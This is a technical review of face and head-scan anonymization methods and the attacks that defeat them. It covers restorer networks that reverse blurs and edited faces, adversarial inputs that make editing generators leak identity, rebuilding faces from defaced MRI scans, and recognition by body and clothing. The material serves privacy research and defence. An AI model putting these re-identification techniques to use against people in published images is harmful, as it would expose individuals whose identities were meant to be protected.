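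If the generator copies somebody else, the picture shows a real person who was never there. Maximov and colleagues checked for this by using two recognisers to try to match each new face with the training person whose code they had used. Neither recogniser did better than guessing. The new faces shared broad traits such as sex and race with the chosen person but otherwise looked very different. This shows that CIAGAN does not simply swap faces, at least on average. The test did not cover pictures of people who were also in the training set.

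Using one code for a person throughout a video keeps the new face consistent, which helps software that tracks people. But if the operator keeps the same code across cameras, anyone can follow that person from place to place by the false face. Maximov and colleagues recommend changing the code whenever someone moves to a new camera.

### Diffusion models

Diffusion models can fill a gap without being trained specifically on faces. LDFA uses the inpainting version of Stable Diffusion 2, a general image generator, to fill in missing regions. It finds each face, cuts it out with a margin of 32 pixels on every side, enlarges the piece to 512 × 512 pixels and gives it to the model without a text prompt. It then pastes only the inner region back into the picture.

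Whether this counts as removal depends on what the diffusion model starts from. It can start from pure noise or from the original picture with noise added, in which case the amount of noise controls how much of the original survives. Klemp and colleagues call their process "image-to-image" and do not say that they blank the face first. Cho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How much of a face is a face*, used a later model of the same family and overwrote the hidden pixels with noise before the model received the picture so that it could not use them, a precaution any operator can take.

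Klemp and colleagues compared the embedding of each face before and after protection, treating a larger distance as better protection. They did not report identification accuracy. LDFA and DeepPrivacy gave similar distances, and the mosaic gave the largest, which is a reason to distrust the measure. About 85% of the faces were smaller than 32 × 32 pixels, so their embeddings were probably poor even before protection. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of whether anyone could identify the people.

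The general model handles false alarms well. When the detector mistook an indicator light for a face, LDFA drew another plausible indicator light, whereas a generator trained only on faces would have drawn a face. An operator can therefore set the detector to mark anything that might be a face, so fewer real faces are left exposed.

Inpainting also discards facial attributes users may want to keep. Rosberg, Štruc and colleagues (2026) write in *HYDRO* that inpainting protects privacy strongly because the model never receives the identity, but that DeepPrivacy neglects expression, gaze, gender and age. This is why many developers prefer editing generators, which receive the original face.

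### Faces that the detector misses

Every method that covers or replaces a face has to find it first, and any face it misses is left unchanged. DeepPrivacy needs both a box and the seven points, which is why it replaced only 43% of the faces in WIDER Face. Hukkelås and colleagues report that just over half of the faces it missed were partly or heavily hidden behind something, and 70% of the rest were smaller than 14 × 14 pixels. About one missed face in seven was neither hidden nor that small. On the street scenes, DeepPrivacy replaced 1,878 of the 3,765 faces.

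LDFA replaced all 3,765 faces, but Klemp and colleagues had counted them with RetinaFace, the detector LDFA also uses. LDFA's perfect score leaves out any face that RetinaFace cannot find.

Dietlmeier and colleagues checked by eye how many faces their detector missed in surveillance pictures. It found about 98% of faces in one collection and about 90% in three others. In a fifth collection, which had very small pictures, it found a face in only 5.7% of the images from one camera at the normal detection threshold. Because blurring a patch of wall does little harm compared with leaving a face exposed, they lowered the threshold and, where the detector still found nothing, covered the place where a face would usually be.

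The problem is worse in video, because one exposed frame is enough to reveal the face. Suppose a detector finds a face in 99% of frames, and a ten-second clip has 250 frames. If the misses were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 92%. Real misses tend to come in runs, such as when someone turns away, so fewer clips would have any misses, but each run would expose several frames. Software can fill these gaps by carrying the box over from neighbouring frames.

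Maximov and colleagues acknowledge that their method and its predecessors can miss faces, which makes them unsuitable for uses that require guaranteed anonymity. Black boxes placed automatically over faces have the same limit. A person can overcome it by checking every frame, at least for a short interview.

### A gap that is too small

Medical journals have long printed photographs of patients with a bar over the eyes. Cho and colleagues tested how much of a face must be covered before a generator can no longer fill in a recognisable one. They took 10,000 artificial portraits, covered different combinations of features, and had the diffusion model SDXL fill each gap. They then compared each result with the original using a standard face verification program. They excluded portraits where any of the fillings had failed, leaving 8,702.

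| Region covered | Filled-in faces that matched the original |
|---|---|
| Eyes | 98.9% |
| Any one feature | 98.0 to 99.9% |
| Three features | 47.3 to 71.5% |
| Eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth | 33.9% |

Noise had replaced the eyes, so the program must have recognised the person by everything else, as in the earlier tests of eye bars.

With all four features covered, one face in three still matched. The paper attributes the drop to covering the core features together, which disrupts the structure of the face. Covering nearly twice that area did not lower the match rate much further. The forehead, cheeks and jawline probably account for some of the remaining matches, along with the hair, which sets the apparent sex and age of the new face.

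These figures are probably higher than a real attack would achieve. Cho and colleagues compared each filled-in picture with the photograph it came from, so the uncovered skin and its lighting were identical in both. They acknowledge that different photographs of the same person would be harder to match, and that artificial faces may be easier to reconstruct than real ones. Passing a threshold is also easier than being the closest match in a gallery, because several similar faces may pass. The experiment still shows that a bar or a small patch does not remove identity, and that an operator should cover the whole face up to the edges of the jaw and hair.

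### Rebuilding faces from head scans

A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan of the head records the skin as well as the brain, and software can display the skin's surface as a three-dimensional face. Researchers therefore *deface* brain scans before sharing them, by deleting the part that contains the face.

In *Pitfalls of defacing whole-head MRI*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct the faces removed from MRI scans. They trained two diffusion models on scans of 180 people. The first takes a defaced scan and generates a coarse version of the whole head, including a face. The second uses that coarse version and the full-resolution defaced scan to add fine detail, one slab of slices at a time. They tested the models on 484 other people, 469 of them from a different collection.

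Researchers measured the average distance between the surface of a face rebuilt from a defaced head scan and that of the real face. For comparison, they fitted an average face for the population to each head. On scans from four common defacing programs, the rebuilt faces were significantly closer to the real ones than the average face was.

The models inferred a face from the shape of what was left, much as a generator infers a jaw from the cheeks above it, rather than recovering the deleted data. They could do so because the rest of a head partly determines its face. A control experiment by Gao and colleagues supports this. When the models started from scans of only the brain, with the skull and everything outside it removed, they failed to produce faces resembling the originals, and their output was a worse match than the average face.

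Surface distance measures shape, and a face can be closer to the real one than the average face is without a friend or a recogniser being able to identify the person. The average face is an easy baseline to improve on, since it contains nothing about the person beyond the size and position of the head. The study shows that defaced scans still hold information about the face, but not how often an attacker could use it to identify someone.

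*Demystifying the likelihood of reidentification in neuroimaging data* estimates the success rate of a simpler attack by simulating matches between defaced scans and a population of realistic size. The match succeeded 0.03–0.8% of the time, depending on whether the attacker also knew details such as age and gender. Filling in an average face before matching raised the rate to 0.6–8.6%. A rebuilt face is closer to the original than the average face is, so using one might raise the rate further.

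The program mri_reface replaces the face with an artificial one instead of leaving a gap. According to *A face-off of MRI research sequences by their need for de-facing*, it reduced successful re-identification to 8% or less. Gao, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested three attacks on it in *Red Teaming mri_reface*. The strongest attack estimated which parts of the scan were artificial, deleted them and filled the gap with a specially trained diffusion model. The rebuilt faces were no closer to the real ones than the population average was. The researchers think the program resists attack because an attacker cannot tell exactly where the artificial region ends, and because that region is larger than the region other programs delete.

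*An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data* (2026) reports that experts lowered their rating of the likelihood of re-identification for defaced scans from 3 to 2, compared with 4 for scans with the face intact. The lower rating applies only to people without visible abnormalities, because an unusual bone structure can still identify someone.

The brain in a head scan can also identify a person. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) reports that software still re-identified people from brain features 66 to 73% of the time in tests of four defacing methods. An attacker needs another scan of the same brain to do this, and few people have one. The equivalent for a photograph is another picture of the same body or clothes, which is easy to find.

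### Recognising people without a face

In *Faceless Person Recognition*, Oh and colleagues (2016) built a system that names people in photo albums even when a black box covers the whole head, hair included. The attacker starts with about ten name-tagged photographs of each person, as on a social network. Neural networks extract features from the head, the body and the scene, and a separate classifier for each person learns which features go with that name. The system then compares pairs of untagged photographs from the same album and favours giving both the same name if they seem to show the same person.

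They tested it on about 600 people from Flickr albums.

| Heads | Tagged photographs from the same event | Tagged photographs from other days |
|---|---|---|
| All visible | 86.4% | 51.1% |
| All covered in black | 71.3% | 23.9% |
| Guessing | About 0.8% | About 2% |

Within one event, covering every head lowered the system's accuracy by only 15 percentage points, because people wore the same clothes in every picture. On another day, when the clothes, place and light had changed, accuracy fell by more than half. The system still correctly named almost one person in four, about 12 times as many as guessing would. It used AlexNet, an image recognition network from 2012, so current software would probably do better.

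Covering a person's head in one photograph protects them much less if it is visible in others. In a preliminary test with tags from other days, the system recognised about 15% of people whose head was covered in a single photograph. Accuracy rose to 39% when the system could also use untagged photographs showing the same person's head. The protection from hiding your face in one party picture therefore depends on what other guests upload. Oh and colleagues conclude that having no tagged pictures from an event protects a person better than blacking out their head in all of them.

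Surveillance systems also match people mainly by body and clothing. *Person re-identification* means finding other pictures of the same person from different cameras, without necessarily knowing their name. Dietlmeier and colleagues tested six such systems on five image collections, before and after blurring the faces.

| Pictures | Right person ranked first |
|---|---|
| Faces visible | 66.7% |
| Faces blurred | 65.5% |
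| Faces blurred, systems retrained on blurred pictures | 66.3% |

On one collection, Dietlmeier and colleagues also set every face pixel to zero, which removed any help the blurred faces may still have given the systems. The best system still ranked the right person first 94.6% of the time, compared with 95.5% on the original pictures. Faces in these pictures are small and often turned away, so removing them took away little information. One of the collections comes from airport cameras that ran from 8 am to 8 pm, and most people would have worn the same clothes throughout.

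Software can therefore follow people from camera to camera almost as well when their faces are hidden. Anyone who can name a person in one picture, from a clear photograph taken that day or from knowing where they were at a certain time, can then find them in the rest.

Replacing the whole body removes more identifying detail than replacing only the face. CIAGAN can do this using a silhouette of the body instead of facial landmarks, and Maximov and colleagues show examples in which the clothes and colours change but the posture stays the same. Because the silhouette comes from the real person, their build and posture remain, as does their walk in a video. The place and any companions also stay in the picture, and only the person who publishes it can judge how much they reveal about the person's identity.

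## Generators that edit the original face

An editing generator receives the whole original face, so it can keep the expression and the direction of the gaze while changing the features that identify the person. An inpainting generator has to estimate both because it never receives the original face. The edited face usually looks like a stranger, and ordinary recognisers rarely match it to the clear image. The file may still contain identifying information, however, because the software computed the new face from the old one.

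### How an editing generator works

HYDRO, the system that Rosberg and colleagues developed, edits a face in four steps.

1. An identity encoder, which is a face recogniser such as ArcFace, computes an embedding of the original face.
2. A generator takes in the original face and the embedding. It compresses the picture in stages and builds it up again, and the embedding steers the result along the way.
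3. The generator outputs a new face and a mask, which holds a number *m* between 0 and 1 for every pixel.
4. The software blends the new face with the original:

output = m × new face + (1 − m) × original

Where *m* is close to 0, the original pixel stays, which keeps hair, glasses or a hand in front of the face in place. HYDRO then adds noise to the picture and removes it again, to make the edit harder to reverse.

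Training pursues several goals at once. For identity, it reduces

1 + cos(original embedding, new embedding)

which is 2 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they point in opposite directions. Other goals penalise changes to the pose, the expression, the gaze and the pixels themselves.

These goals conflict, and an easy compromise is to change the facial features ArcFace measures and leave the rest of the face nearly unchanged. None of the goals penalises faint traces of the old face that ArcFace ignores.

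### Why the most different face is a bad choice

Rosberg, Aksoy and colleagues (2023) showed in *FIVA* that pushing the new identity as far as possible from the old one harms privacy. If the original face's embedding is *z*, the furthest embedding is −*z*. If a system replaced every embedding with its opposite, an ordinary search would always fail, but an attacker could multiply the protected face's embedding by −1 and search again. The closest match would be the original person.

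FIVA, their editing system, therefore chooses a new identity whose embedding is roughly at right angles to the original's. It picks from a prepared set of embeddings, each a blend of two people from a training collection. The embeddings of two strangers are usually nearly at right angles, so knowing this rule hardly helps an attacker narrow the search. Recognisers set to a false acceptance rate of 1 in 1,000 matched none of FIVA's faces to the original person.

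For video, FIVA stores a list that pairs each real embedding with its false one, so a person keeps the same new face from frame to frame. The operator has to guard or delete this list, because anyone who obtained it could look up the real embedding behind each false face.

HYDRO's training goal also favours the opposite embedding, so a search with the sign reversed would be a natural test of that system too.

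### Editing through a code or through noise

Other systems edit a face less directly, and they differ in how much of the original reaches the model.

| System | What it receives of the original face | How it changes the identity |
|---|---|---|
| FIVA, HYDRO | The whole face | An embedding steers the generator |
| RiDDLE | A code computed from the whole face | A password alters the code |
| NullFace | Noise from which the model can rebuild the whole picture | The model steers away from the person's embedding |
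| Reverse Personalization | The same kind of noise | The model steers away from the person's embedding |
| ID²Face | A degraded copy of the face, its landmarks and its embedding | A random identity replaces the person's |

*RiDDLE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) first finds a code from which the generator StyleGAN2 produces a close likeness of the face, a step called *GAN inversion*. A second network combines the code with a password, and StyleGAN2 produces a new face from the result. Detail that the code cannot express never reaches the new face, but the code has to hold much of the person's identity because RiDDLE is designed to restore the face later.

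Kung, Varanka and colleagues (2025), in *NullFace*, use a diffusion model. NullFace first works out which noise would have produced the original photograph. For each step *t*, it computes

z_t = (x_{t−1} − μ_t) / σ_t

where x_{t−1} is a slightly less noisy version of the photograph, μ_t is the model's prediction of it and σ_t is the strength of the noise at that step. Running the model again with the same noise brings the original back. The noise therefore holds the whole picture in another form, although it looks random.

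NullFace then runs the model forward again with the person's embedding multiplied by a negative number, which pushes the result away from that person. In the main test, it did this only in the last part of the process, to preserve the pose and expression. Recognisers matched 0.2 to 0.4% of the protected faces to their originals.

Kung and colleagues also tested the model without giving it the original face, by replacing the noise step with ordinary inpainting and keeping the same steering by embedding. The matching rate fell from 0.1–0.6% to 0–0.1%, but the error in expression rose by more than half and the error in pose more than doubled. The edited faces therefore kept slightly more identity than the inpainted ones, and this was detectable even with a recogniser not adjusted for the protection.

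The later method by Kung, Varanka and Sebe, in *Reverse Personalization*, makes the dependence on the original explicit. Leaving out an optional text prompt, each step computes

new picture = original picture + (steered prediction − unsteered prediction)

where the original picture carries the amount of noise that belongs to that step. If the two predictions agree, the output is the original photograph. Recognisers matched between 0.8 and 4.8% of the protected faces, depending on the recogniser and the collection of photographs.

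Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Inference Intervention*, withhold more. Their model, ID²Face, receives a deliberately degraded copy of the face region and the landmarks, which carry the expression and shape. For the new identity, it draws a random vector *r* and removes the part that points towards the original identity *v*:

u = r − (r · v / ‖v‖²) v

If *v* is (1, 0) and *r* is (0.6, 0.8), removing the part of *r* that lies along *v* leaves (0, 0.8), which is at right angles to *v*. In a search for the closest match, ArcFace found none of the right people, while two other recognisers, AdaFace and TopoFR, found 0.4 to 1.2% of them. The AdaFace and TopoFR results are the better guide, because the developers had used ArcFace to train the model.

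ID²Face lies between editing and inpainting. Anything still visible in the degraded copy can carry over to the new face, as can identifying detail in the landmarks.

All these matching rates come from naive recognition, so they say little about an attacker who studies how the system changes faces.

### Reversing the edited faces

In the FIVA study, Rosberg and colleagues were the first to test editing generators against an attacker's network trained on pairs of original and edited faces. The network undid the edits well enough for face recognition to succeed, both on FIVA's output and on the output of face-swapping models used for anonymization.

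They also gave the network unedited photographs. It left the identity in these almost unchanged, so the size of the change could be used to detect edited pictures. This supports their explanation that the network responds to traces left by the generator rather than simply guessing a face.

The HYDRO study repeated the attack on seven systems, using a separate network for each. Rosberg and colleagues tested them on ten frames from each video in FaceForensics++. Before the attack, recognisers matched almost nobody for most of the systems, and the rates were lowest for RiDDLE, FIVA and HYDRO. The table gives the share of people matched after the attack, averaged over five recognisers.

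| System | Designed to be reversible | FAR 1 in 1,000 | FAR 1 in 10,000 | FAR 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIT | Yes | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| G2Face | Yes | 100% | 96% | 89% |
| FaceDancer | No | 99% | 95% | 87% |
| SimSwap | No | 97% | 88% | 79% |
| FIVA | No | 94% | 82% | 72% |
| RiDDLE | Yes | 47% | 36% | 17% |
| HYDRO | No | 8% | 5% | 2% |

FIT and G2Face deliberately keep the identity in the image, so their scores are not surprising. Rosberg and colleagues combined the face-swapping models FaceDancer and SimSwap with FIVA's method for choosing new identities. FaceDancer, SimSwap and FIVA were not designed to be reversible, but the attack recovered nearly everyone at the loosest threshold.

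The averages at the strictest threshold understate the danger because they include one weak recogniser, which an attacker would not use. On FIVA's restored faces, FaceNet matched 4% of people at a FAR of 1 in 100,000, while the other four recognisers matched 84 to 94%.

RiDDLE's lower score may reflect the detail that its code leaves out, but an attacker could exceed 47%, since Kashyap and Ali's network reached 80% on other photographs.

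The test searched for matches across the whole collection of video frames, which probably included the unedited version of each frame, or neighbouring frames with the same light and pose. An attacker who has only a different photograph of the victim would do worse. Rosberg and colleagues ran the attack themselves, on their own system and its competitors, so someone else still needs to test HYDRO's result.

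They compared ordinary matching rates for DeepPrivacy and CIAGAN, but did not try to reverse either of these or any other inpainting generator. The FIVA study had marked the attack as not applicable to inpainting. Landmarks and surroundings can still leak some identity, and their study does not measure how much safer inpainting is.

### How an invisible trace can carry a face

Editing leaves some visible traces of the original face, such as the expression, the skin tone and any pixels outside the mask. Other traces can be too faint for a viewer to notice.

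A generator could hide a person's identity in small pixel changes. For example, it might give a cheek pixel the value 140 for one person and 141 for another, a difference that viewers can't see but software can read without error. A colour picture 256 pixels square holds 196,608 values, and each could store one bit through a change of one level. A face embedding of 512 numbers at 8 bits each takes 4,096 bits, about 2% of that space.

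This can happen even if the generator was not designed to store an embedding. FIVA's generator, for example, has shortcuts that carry detail from the original picture directly to the layers that draw the new one. Small differences between people can pass through these shortcuts, and an attack network trained on pairs learns which of them matter.

Random noise hides such traces because the attacker cannot predict and subtract it. If noise with a standard deviation of 5 levels is added to the cheek pixel, the attacker learns almost nothing about the original value from whether the pixel reads 140 or 141.

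As with Gaussian noise over a whole face, averaging can undo this protection. If a thousand pixels all carry the same one-level difference, the error falls from 5 levels to about 0.16. Information theory gives a ceiling for each value in the picture:

bits ≤ ½ log₂(1 + s²/n²)

Here *s* is the strength of the trace and *n* is the strength of the noise. For a trace of one level and noise of 5 levels, the ceiling for the whole picture is over 5,000 bits. Noise of 18 levels lowers it to about 440, still far more than the 33 needed to single out anyone alive. Noise alone therefore gives no guarantee. It probably works because nothing makes an editing generator spread its traces in a way that would survive noise.

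#### What HYDRO's noise achieved

Rosberg and colleagues tested HYDRO with and without its last two steps. They measured picture quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a set of generated pictures with real ones. A lower FID is better. On the usual pixel scale for diffusion models, the table's three noise strengths correspond to about 5, 13 and 18 grey levels.

| After editing | Matched, FAR 1 in 1,000 | Matched, FAR 1 in 100,000 | FID |
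|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 97% | 77% | 7.3 |
| Noise of 5 levels | 4% | Under 1% | 144.1 |
| Noise of 5 levels, then denoising | 14% | 4% | 3.9 |
| Noise of 13 levels, then denoising | 10% | 2% | 3.6 |
| Noise of 18 levels, then denoising | 8% | 2% | 4.1 |

Without the noise, HYDRO was as reversible as the other editing generators. Adding noise of about 5 levels stopped most of the recovery but degraded the pictures, so a diffusion model trained to remove noise was used to repair them. HYDRO's headline score of 8% was measured at the strongest noise, but the picture quality reported for the finished system comes from the middle setting, where the attack matched 10%.

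Denoising raised the matching rate from 4% to 14% at the same noise strength. A denoiser that works only from the noisy picture cannot add information about the person, but HYDRO's denoiser also receives the original face's embedding, multiplied by −1. The software then blends the result with the original photograph again. Either step could restore some of the person's identity, and the FIVA study had already shown that a reversed embedding identifies the person. The cleaner picture may also be easier for the attack network to use.

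An attacker needs to recover only enough of the face for a match. Rosberg and colleagues correctly argue that recovering the exact edited picture from before the noise requires knowing that noise and the denoiser's prediction, but a match doesn't require the exact picture. At a match rate of 8%, a publisher who released pictures of 1,000 people would expose about 80 of them to an attacker with a suitable set of clear pictures.

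### Methods that are reversible on purpose

Some developers want authorised people to be able to restore the face. *Secure and Reversible Face Anonymization with Diffusion Models* (Labarbarie, Itier and Puech, 2025) gives the examples of filmed testimony and criminal investigations that use security camera footage. A reversible method has to keep the identity somewhere, either in the published picture or in a separate file. It therefore obfuscates the identity without removing it, however new the face looks, and its protection depends on who can read the stored information.

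*G2Face* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that takes the original face and a random false identity, draws a new face and hides the original identity embedding in it. A small second network extracts this embedding, and the first network uses it to redraw the original face. Yang and colleagues call the embedding a password, but it is stored in the picture itself. Labarbarie and colleagues point out that anyone with the software can therefore restore the face without a secret key.

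RiDDLE uses a secret password. The right one restores the face, and a wrong one produces another stranger's face, so an attacker who guesses cannot easily tell whether the guess was right. In tests by Li and colleagues, recognisers identified 2 to 3% of the protected faces and at least 99.6% of those restored with the right password. *iFADIT* (2025) also uses the same password to change the identity and to restore it.

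Labarbarie and colleagues' own method uses a diffusion model. It turns the face into noise without any randomness, so the same face always gives the same noise. A 128-bit key then determines which noise values in the face region change sign, and the model turns the altered noise into a new face. If the noise is (0.8, −1.2, 0.3, −0.5) and the key gives the signs (+, −, −, +), the altered noise is (0.8, 1.2, −0.3, −0.5). Applying the same signs again restores the original noise. A key that differs by one bit gives quite different signs and a different face.

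The four methods were compared on pairs of photographs of the same person, with one photograph in each pair protected and then matched with the other. The table gives the share of pairs that ArcFace accepted as the same person at a false accept rate of 1 in 1,000. When neither photograph was protected, ArcFace accepted 99% of the pairs.

| Method | Protected | Restored as designed |
|---|---|---|
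| RiDDLE, from the picture alone | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| RiDDLE, with its code saved separately | 0.6% | 29.9% |
| iFADIT | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| G2Face | 0.6% | 76.3% |
| Labarbarie and colleagues' method | 0.6% | 70.5% |

RiDDLE restored almost nobody from the published picture alone, even with the right password. Li and colleagues probably got a much higher figure because they kept the altered code, which can be recovered only roughly from the picture. But Kashyap and Ali's network identified most people in RiDDLE's pictures without any password, so a failed restoration does not show that the identity has been removed, and the password protects less than the designers intended.

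When Labarbarie and colleagues tested their method with wrong keys, recognition failed completely. That rules out an attacker who guesses the key, but not one who has a clear picture and its protected version, as with a fixed shuffle. Because the diffusion model is public, such an attacker could turn both pictures into noise and compare the signs. Turning a picture back into noise is not exact, so the comparison would contain errors, but several pairs would correct many of them. The signs would then help restore every other picture protected with the same key.

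### Altered inputs that make the system leak

An attacker can also interfere before the editing starts by making the generator's identity encoder compute the wrong embedding. The generator uses this embedding to determine whom the new face should not resemble, so it may make the face less like somebody else and leave the real identity in the output.

*Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems*, a second 2026 study by Rosberg and colleagues, tested this on a version of FIVA. They altered photographs from FaceForensics++ with patterns designed to mislead an identity encoder, including fine noise and artificial fog and snow. They then edited the photographs with FIVA and used six recognisers to search for matches to the results. The table shows the matching rates averaged over all the kinds of alteration.

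| Encoder used to calculate the alteration | FAR 1 in 1,000 | FAR 1 in 10,000 | FAR 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered photographs) | 0.2% | Under 0.1% | 0% |
| FaceNet | 1.7% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| CosFace | 8.5% | 4.9% | 1.4% |
| ElasticFace | 8.9% | 5.4% | 1.6% |
| ArcFace, the one FIVA uses | 20.1% | 14.7% | 7.3% |

The attack works best when the attacker knows FIVA's encoder, but an alteration calculated for a similar encoder also works. Alterations calculated for FaceNet had little effect, probably because FaceNet compares faces differently from ArcFace.

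The attacker must control the picture before the system edits it, so this attack does not threaten photographs that an operator has already protected. Someone who supplies pictures to an automatic service could use it. In earlier work that the study cites, a sticker worn on the face misled face recognisers. Real fog or snow might cause smaller leaks without any attacker. Adding noise after the editing would not help much, because the leaked identity is by then part of the visible face.

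Rosberg and colleagues propose two defences. Training the encoder on altered photographs cut the worst-case leak from 20.1% to between 10.7 and 12.0%. It also raised the average rate on unaltered photographs from 0.2% to 1.0%, entirely because of one of the six recognisers.

The other defence slightly blurs the copy of the photograph that goes to the encoder. The generator still receives the sharp version, so the output stays clear. Combined with the retrained encoder, the blur reduced the leak at a FAR of 1 in 100,000 to almost nothing. The tests used alterations calculated for three other encoders. The paper leaves for future work the case of an attacker who knows about the blur and designs the alteration to survive it.

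## Fifteen methods under one attack, and what protection costs

The experiments so far used different photographs, recognisers and attackers, so comparing their scores would not show whether a blur, a shuffle or a generated face protects identity best. *Fantômas*, by Todt and colleagues, first posted in 2022 and published in 2024, tested fifteen methods against the same attack. The claim that attackers can recover an obfuscated identity but not a removed one rests largely on this experiment.

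### The design

Todt and colleagues kept the 5,000 people with the most pictures in CelebA, about 27 each, and set aside 200 of them to supply the faces that k-Same mixes in. They trained the attack on 4,500 people and tested it on the other 300, whose faces were not in the training data. Where a photograph showed several people, they used the largest face, because it usually holds the most identifying detail.

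The restorer is an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it. Two convolutional layers, each followed by a step that halves the width, reduce the protected face from 224 pixels across to 56. The linear layer that lets the network undo shuffles comes next. Two more layers each double the width, and a last one produces the three colour channels. The linear layer covers 56 × 56 positions, so it needs about 10 million weights if each position carries one number and about 40 million if each carries two.

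Todt and colleagues trained the network to raise the SSIM score between the restored and clear faces. They then gave the restored faces to four ready-made recognisers, including FaceNet and ArcFace, with a gallery of about 6,000 other pictures of the same 300 people. They used clear gallery pictures because restored faces matched those better. Average accuracy over the fifteen methods was 49.2% with a clear gallery and 27.1% with a protected one.

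They compared these scores with those from naive and parrot recognition, Pix2Pix and, for some methods, specialised tools such as a Wiener filter for blurs.

### Results by class

Before presenting their results, Todt and colleagues predicted that shuffles would be perfectly reversible and that most other methods would be partly reversible. They expected k-Same and generated faces to be irreversible because these methods overwrite almost all identifying information. The results mostly matched these predictions, and eleven of the fifteen methods were at least partly reversible.

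| Type of change | Methods | Result with the restorer |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | Block permutation, pixel relocation | Almost fully reversed |
| Greying half the pixels | DP Snow | Almost fully reversed |
| Faint changes aimed at software | Fawkes | Highly reversible |
| Averaging neighbouring pixels | Gaussian blur, pixelation, DP-Pix | Partly reversed |
| Adding noise or an overlay | Gaussian noise, k-RTIO | Partly reversed |
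| Covering the eyes | Eye bar | Partly reversed |
| Keeping a sample of pixels | DP Samp | Barely reversed |
| Averaging several people | Two versions of k-Same | Accuracy never above 15% |
| Generating a new face | DeepPrivacy, CIAGAN | Accuracy never above 15% |

A score of 15% is low, but among 300 people it would be 45 times the 0.33% expected from guessing.

The headline of eleven methods also covers a wide range, down to DP Samp, where restoration hardly helped.

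Todt and colleagues measure *reversibility* by how much restoration improves on naive recognition, relative to the score on clear pictures. They point out that reversibility is not the same as privacy. For example, a method that replaces the face but leaves distinctive hair would count as irreversible if restoration didn't help the recogniser, even though the hair might still identify the person.

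### Three causes of reversibility

Todt and colleagues give three reasons why attacks succeed:

- **The method obfuscated the identity without removing it.** Blurs and mosaics average the information, and shuffles only move it.
- **The method left parts of the face alone.** An eye bar leaves the mouth and jaw, and DP Snow leaves half the pixels.
- **The designer relied on an unsuitable formal guarantee.** DP Snow's proof concerns single pixels, not people.

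Only the first two explain how an attacker recovers the face. An unsuitable proof explains why a designer might not notice a weakness.

The first cause is also hard to apply in advance. Todt and colleagues class DP Samp with blurring and pixelation, which average information without removing it, yet their restorer gained very little on it. They class k-Same as overwriting the identity with other people's data, although at their setting of *k* = 10 each pixel still includes a tenth of the victim's pixel value. k-RTIO also mixes the victim's pixels with other pictures, and the restorer partly separated them. The difference between k-Same and k-RTIO is probably one of degree. k-Same keeps a small share of the victim's image and mixes in similar faces, which are harder to separate from the victim's than k-RTIO's shuffled blocks.

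### What the low scores prove

A high score in this experiment proves that the attack works, but after a low score a different attack might still succeed. Todt and colleagues kept theirs simple to make the results easier to interpret.

Todt and colleagues acknowledge that SSIM was not the ideal training goal. SSIM measures how closely a restored face resembles the original's pixels, but the attacker needs to identify the person. An *identity loss*, which penalises the distance between the embeddings of the restored and clear faces, would suit that goal better. They also chose the network's settings by testing only on blurred pictures, so a version tuned for k-Same or DeepPrivacy might have done better against those methods.

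The study tested each method at one strength. By OpenCV's rule, the 29-pixel kernel of its Gaussian blur corresponds to a σ of 4.7 pixels, or 2% of the width of the face. "Partly reversible" therefore describes a mild blur. The study doesn't show how a much stronger blur, or k-Same with *k* = 2, would have performed.

The attack also depends on suitable training pairs. When Todt and colleagues trained the restorer on blurs with kernels of 21, 25, 33 or 37 pixels and tested it on a 29-pixel blur, accuracy fell as the training kernel's size moved further from 29. The training faces matter less. A restorer trained on DigiFace-1M, a collection of computer-generated people, still worked well on real celebrities for most methods, so an attacker doesn't need to collect real faces for those methods.

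Parrot recognition beat the restorer on k-Same-Eigen, DeepPrivacy and CIAGAN, as it did on the eye bar. An attacker could therefore score higher than the restorer on three of the four methods that the study presents as irreversible.

### Retraining the recogniser instead

Hanisch and colleagues tested ten of the same methods without restoring the faces. They retrained ArcFace on protected pictures of 9,000 people, then used it to identify 1,000 others from CelebA, each with 8 to 20 pictures. Guessing would succeed 0.1% of the time.

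With every recogniser they had not retrained in this way, accuracy stayed below 30% for all methods except Fawkes. With the retrained ArcFace, accuracy rose above 60% for blur, DP Snow and Fawkes. The blur was much stronger than in *Fantômas*. Its 101-pixel kernel corresponds to a σ of about 7% of the face's width, compared with 5% for the heavy blur that Revelio reversed. An eye bar 140 pixels high, more than half the picture's height, still left accuracy above 30%.

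Only CIAGAN, DP Samp and k-Same-Pixel stayed below 30%. DeepPrivacy did not, although its generator never receives the pixels of the original face. The retrained recogniser may have learnt to use the hair, the skin around the edge of the new face or the backdrop. DeepPrivacy may also have missed some faces and left them unchanged. The experiment does not separate these explanations. In either case, the published picture would still identify the person without anyone having recovered deleted pixels.

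The best recogniser on clear pictures was not always the best on protected ones. Eigenfaces did worst on clear faces but beat most of the others on blurred faces and on DP-Pix. CIAGAN was the only method on which ArcFace did better without retraining than with it. Hanisch and colleagues suggest that CIAGAN's changing replacement faces made it hard for ArcFace to learn anything useful.

#### Choosing whom to test

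Hanisch and colleagues also varied the number of people and found that accuracy rose in smaller groups by more than the better odds of guessing could explain. It rose further when they chose people who remained easy to tell apart after protection. For groups of 15 to 500 people, their two best selection methods gave scores more than 10 percentage points above the best of ten random selections.

In *SEBA*, Todt, Hanisch and Strufe (2024) combined this approach with the restorer from *Fantômas*. They chose 100 people, each of whose protected pictures lay close together and far from everyone else's, then compared DeepPrivacy with blurs and eye bars of several strengths. The strongest blurs and bars brought recognition accuracy below 40%, and in some cases below 30%, while accuracy was higher with DeepPrivacy.

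The strongest blur had a 195-pixel kernel, which corresponds to a σ of about 13% of the width of a 224-pixel face. Even so, no method brought the attack's accuracy close to the 1% expected from guessing.

For these three methods, recognising the protected faces directly worked better than restoring them first. Over the range of strengths, the blur protected faces better than the eye bar against direct recognition but worse against restoration. A developer who ran only one of the tests could therefore pick the wrong method.

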